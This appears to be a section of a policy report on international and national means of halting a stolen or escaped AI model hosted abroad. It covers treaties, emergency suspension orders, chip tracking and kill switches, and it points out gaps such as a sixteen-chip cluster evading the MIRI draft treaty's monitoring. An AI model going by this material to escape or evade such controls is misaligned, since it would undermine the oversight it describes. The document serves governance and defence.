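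These measures would make it faster to obtain authority after the first disaster, though perhaps not during it. No state has accepted the draft, so it is not binding, and the teams would be least useful where existing law is weakest. The international network of safety institutes, which Chatham House sees as the teams' likely home, launched in 2024 without China. Chatham House replies that complete improvisation would be too slow, and that allies already trust each other enough to begin.

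The nuclear precedent mostly supports the case for early drafting. Governments adopted conventions on warning and assistance within months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, partly because experts had written non-binding guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. But governments did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994. An AI disaster might similarly produce a notification treaty within a year and leave inspections for much later.

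### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to reach an agreement without waiting for a disaster. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a global deal, presenting Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November, Burnham named the planned agreement the Manchester Compact.

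The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

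The reporting guardrail would help with detection. The promise that people can step in comes closest to a duty to stop a model, but it does not specify who must step in when the model is in another country. The government has so far published aims but no treaty text. Its AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, lists the obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so one large member could remove any firm duty from the text. Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates have many data centres but are not G20 members. Britain will also negotiate without an AI law of its own because it has put international agreement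 first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

A non-binding compact could still be a useful start, since it needs no ratification and the G20 includes both the United States and China. The most practical part may be Burnham's offer to share the AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries. A willing host state without specialists could use that help even if the G20 reaches no agreement.

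### Emergency orders to hosts

A state can't carry out a foreign suspension order against a host if its own law gives nobody the power to issue one. Perez proposes filling that gap in national law. Every party that controls a site where a system can be halted would have to remain able to halt it there and do so when ordered. The parties would also have to write a joint plan before the system goes into service, because no single company controls every site.

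An agency could order compute providers, model-hosting services and the gateways that connect AI agents to their tools to interrupt a particular activity if necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. The order would have to give reasons, limit disruption to other customers and state the conditions for restarting. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and those affected could get a prompt review.

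Perez's proposal would be more useful against a stolen or escaped model than the AI Kill Switch Act, because it covers companies that only rent out processors and doesn't require the damage to have happened already. No legislature has enacted it. An agency could misuse such a power, as critics said the US government did with its directive to Anthropic in June 2026. The proposal's time limit, written reasons and prompt review answer much of that concern, though customers could still lose several days of service to a mistaken order.

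Perez also wants hosts to be able to authenticate a stop command and check that its sender has the authority to give it. Otherwise, an attacker could shut down a hospital's systems by sending a forged one. These checks matter more across borders, because a technician in C is unlikely to recognise a genuine order from A's regulator.

Voluntary cooperation is the alternative, and it has worked before. Security companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain the Conficker worm, which began infecting computers in November 2008. But one participant, quoted by Perez, said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A host earning money from a stolen model could decline to join.

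### Carrying out another state's order

If states adopted similar emergency powers, they could agree to carry out each other's orders, as EU members already do for terrorist content and frozen property. Such an agreement for AI would prevent delays when C is willing to help but slow. A's regulator would send its suspension order directly to the host in C, which would have to obey within hours, though C's authorities could still review and cancel the order.

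States could borrow a rule from maritime law for dealing with governments that tend not to answer requests. Under a 2004 agreement with Liberia, whose flag many of the world's merchant ships fly, American officers can ask to board a Liberian ship in international waters if they suspect it is carrying materials for weapons of mass destruction. If Liberia acknowledges the request but doesn't reply within two hours, the officers may treat its silence as permission. A 2005 protocol on maritime safety lets other states accept a similar rule with a four-hour limit.

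Governments could adapt the Liberian rule for AI by consenting in advance to the suspension of a named account unless they object within a few hours. That period should start when A delivers the request, because under the Liberian rule a government could avoid giving consent by never acknowledging receipt. A would then not need to plead necessity, as it must when it acts without C's agreement.

The comparison with ships is limited because boarding takes place at sea, while a data centre is on C's territory and may hold its ministries' files. C would be much more likely to agree if the host's own staff carried out the suspension, touched only one account and preserved everything in it. They could resume the service if C later cancelled the order.

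C would also worry that A might use the arrangement against a commercial rival or a political opponent. The agreement could allow suspension only for a well-evidenced theft or a danger to life, and require A to compensate the customer for a wrongful suspension. But if a thief had altered the weights, C's officials might need more than a few hours to check the claim of theft.

Common duties for cloud companies would be a more modest step. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* compares nine areas of AI policy and finds strong benefits from international cooperation in overseeing compute providers and monitoring incidents. One of its criteria is whether companies or customers can escape a rule by moving to another country. A thief could do this by finding a host that does not check who its customers are, so shared rules on identifying customers and suspending accounts would leave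 fewer such hosts.

These arrangements would not bind a state that refused to join. Member states could still require any host that wanted access to their customers or chips to follow the common rules everywhere it operated, but a purely local host could ignore those rules.

### A treaty with inspectors

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a much more demanding draft treaty. The treaty aims to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it can be done safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would run the inspections.

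The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the technical body could order a pause if a model showed worrying abilities or behaviour. Within 120 days, members would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s into declared facilities, and then update a register of these clusters at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years for 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored cluster could not quickly complete a forbidden run.

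The treaty would help recover a stolen model mainly by making it easier to find the machines and get into the building. A would have a list of C's large data centres, and C would have agreed to inspections before any dispute arose. According to the draft's commentary, chips concentrated in known places are also easier to disable.

The draft treaty regulates training, but a thief would want to run a model that is already trained. The treaty requires monitoring only above sixteen H100s, so a thief who owned exactly sixteen could run a trillion-weight model without monitoring. If the thief rented sixteen in a declared data centre instead, inspectors would see someone running an existing model, which the treaty generally allows.

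Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. They also consider it infeasible to stop people from using models whose weights are already public, though they think a treaty could prevent large modifications. Seven months after their November 2025 draft, the US government considered two finished models dangerous enough to restrict, so controls on inference may have become necessary sooner than Scher and colleagues assumed.

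Drafters can also choose a limit that fails to serve its purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* describes how the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, after which the Soviet Union planned a weapon that would come down before completing an orbit. A sixteen-chip limit invites similar evasion. It would also need to shrink if methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, an equivalent limit after three years would be less than one chip. They would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, a step they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea.

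### Non-members and abuse

The MIRI draft treaty would deny AI chips to states that did not join. If that failed, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues defend these measures by arguing that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. That is a serious argument for acting, but a treaty does not bind states that never joined it, so an operation in a non-member's data centre would be no easier to justify than it is today.

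Power inside the coalition would also be unequal. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. A pause order against an American or Chinese project would therefore last only as long as that project's government accepted it. Scher and colleagues reply that neither country would join on other terms, which is probably true. But smaller states would accept inspections and limits that the two strongest members could block for themselves.

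Another objection is that governments could use chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers to repress people. The proposed safeguards are narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries. Scher and colleagues also argue that the present course is more dangerous, because it could give a handful of people control over the most powerful technology. Readers who expect superintelligence soon will find that argument persuasive, but others may reasonably think the powers excessive.

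No government has adopted the MIRI draft, and its drafters say the political will doesn't exist yet. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that the United States sees no reason to restrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outsiders' access to confidential weights and training processes. The draft requires such access, though under supervision, with logs and a ban on removing data. As a first stage, its drafters suggest confidence-building and transparency measures, much like the notification proposals.

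In July 2026, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to deliberately slow AI development, and in September the heads of several companies endorsed a related proposal. Perez points out that such plans govern how fast new models arrive but do not establish who may stop a model that is already running.

### Technical capacities for halting

Even with full political agreement, states would need ways to find chips, control them and check the result. Barnett and colleagues rate such measures by technological readiness. A high rating means no technical hurdle remains, a medium rating means real use would take significant effort, and a low rating means no working prototype exists. The last column relates some of these measures to the steps in stopping a model abroad.

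| Measure | Readiness | Step it would help with |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High | Locating |
| Periodic inspections of data centres | High | Locating and verifying |
| Controls at the data centre, such as kill switches for chips | High | Carrying out |
| Moving chips into declared data centres | Medium | Locating |
| Better security for model weights | Medium | Preventing the theft |
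| Chips that report their own location | Low | Locating |
| Limits on use built into the chip | Low | Carrying out |
| Monitoring consumer computers | Low | Locating small models |

Most of what a cooperative state would need to stop a large model is therefore available now. The missing technology matters most when the host state refuses to help. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless someone periodically renews their authorisation. This would work even in a data centre that no foreign official could enter.

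Requiring chips to have their authorization renewed to keep working would be the most direct technical way to deal with an uncooperative state, but whoever controlled the renewals could also shut down computers used by another country's hospitals or ministries. Perez notes that everything would depend on who decides to withhold a renewal and on what evidence. Countries that distrusted the decision-maker would buy other chips, and chips already in use would probably be unaffected. Giving several governments joint control over renewals might reassure buyers, but any one of them could then delay a shutdown.

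*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that several imperfect verification methods could work well in combination, and that good verification might make governments more willing to sign a treaty. It also warns that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make checking much harder. Even good inspections of data centres would not rule out a hidden copy of the weights.

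Perez proposes measures for when a halt fails or comes too late. The law could impose a delay before certain actions become irreversible, for instance by holding a large payment before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum service without AI and keep copies of essential records where no agent could reach them. A country could adopt all of these rules without the host state's agreement.
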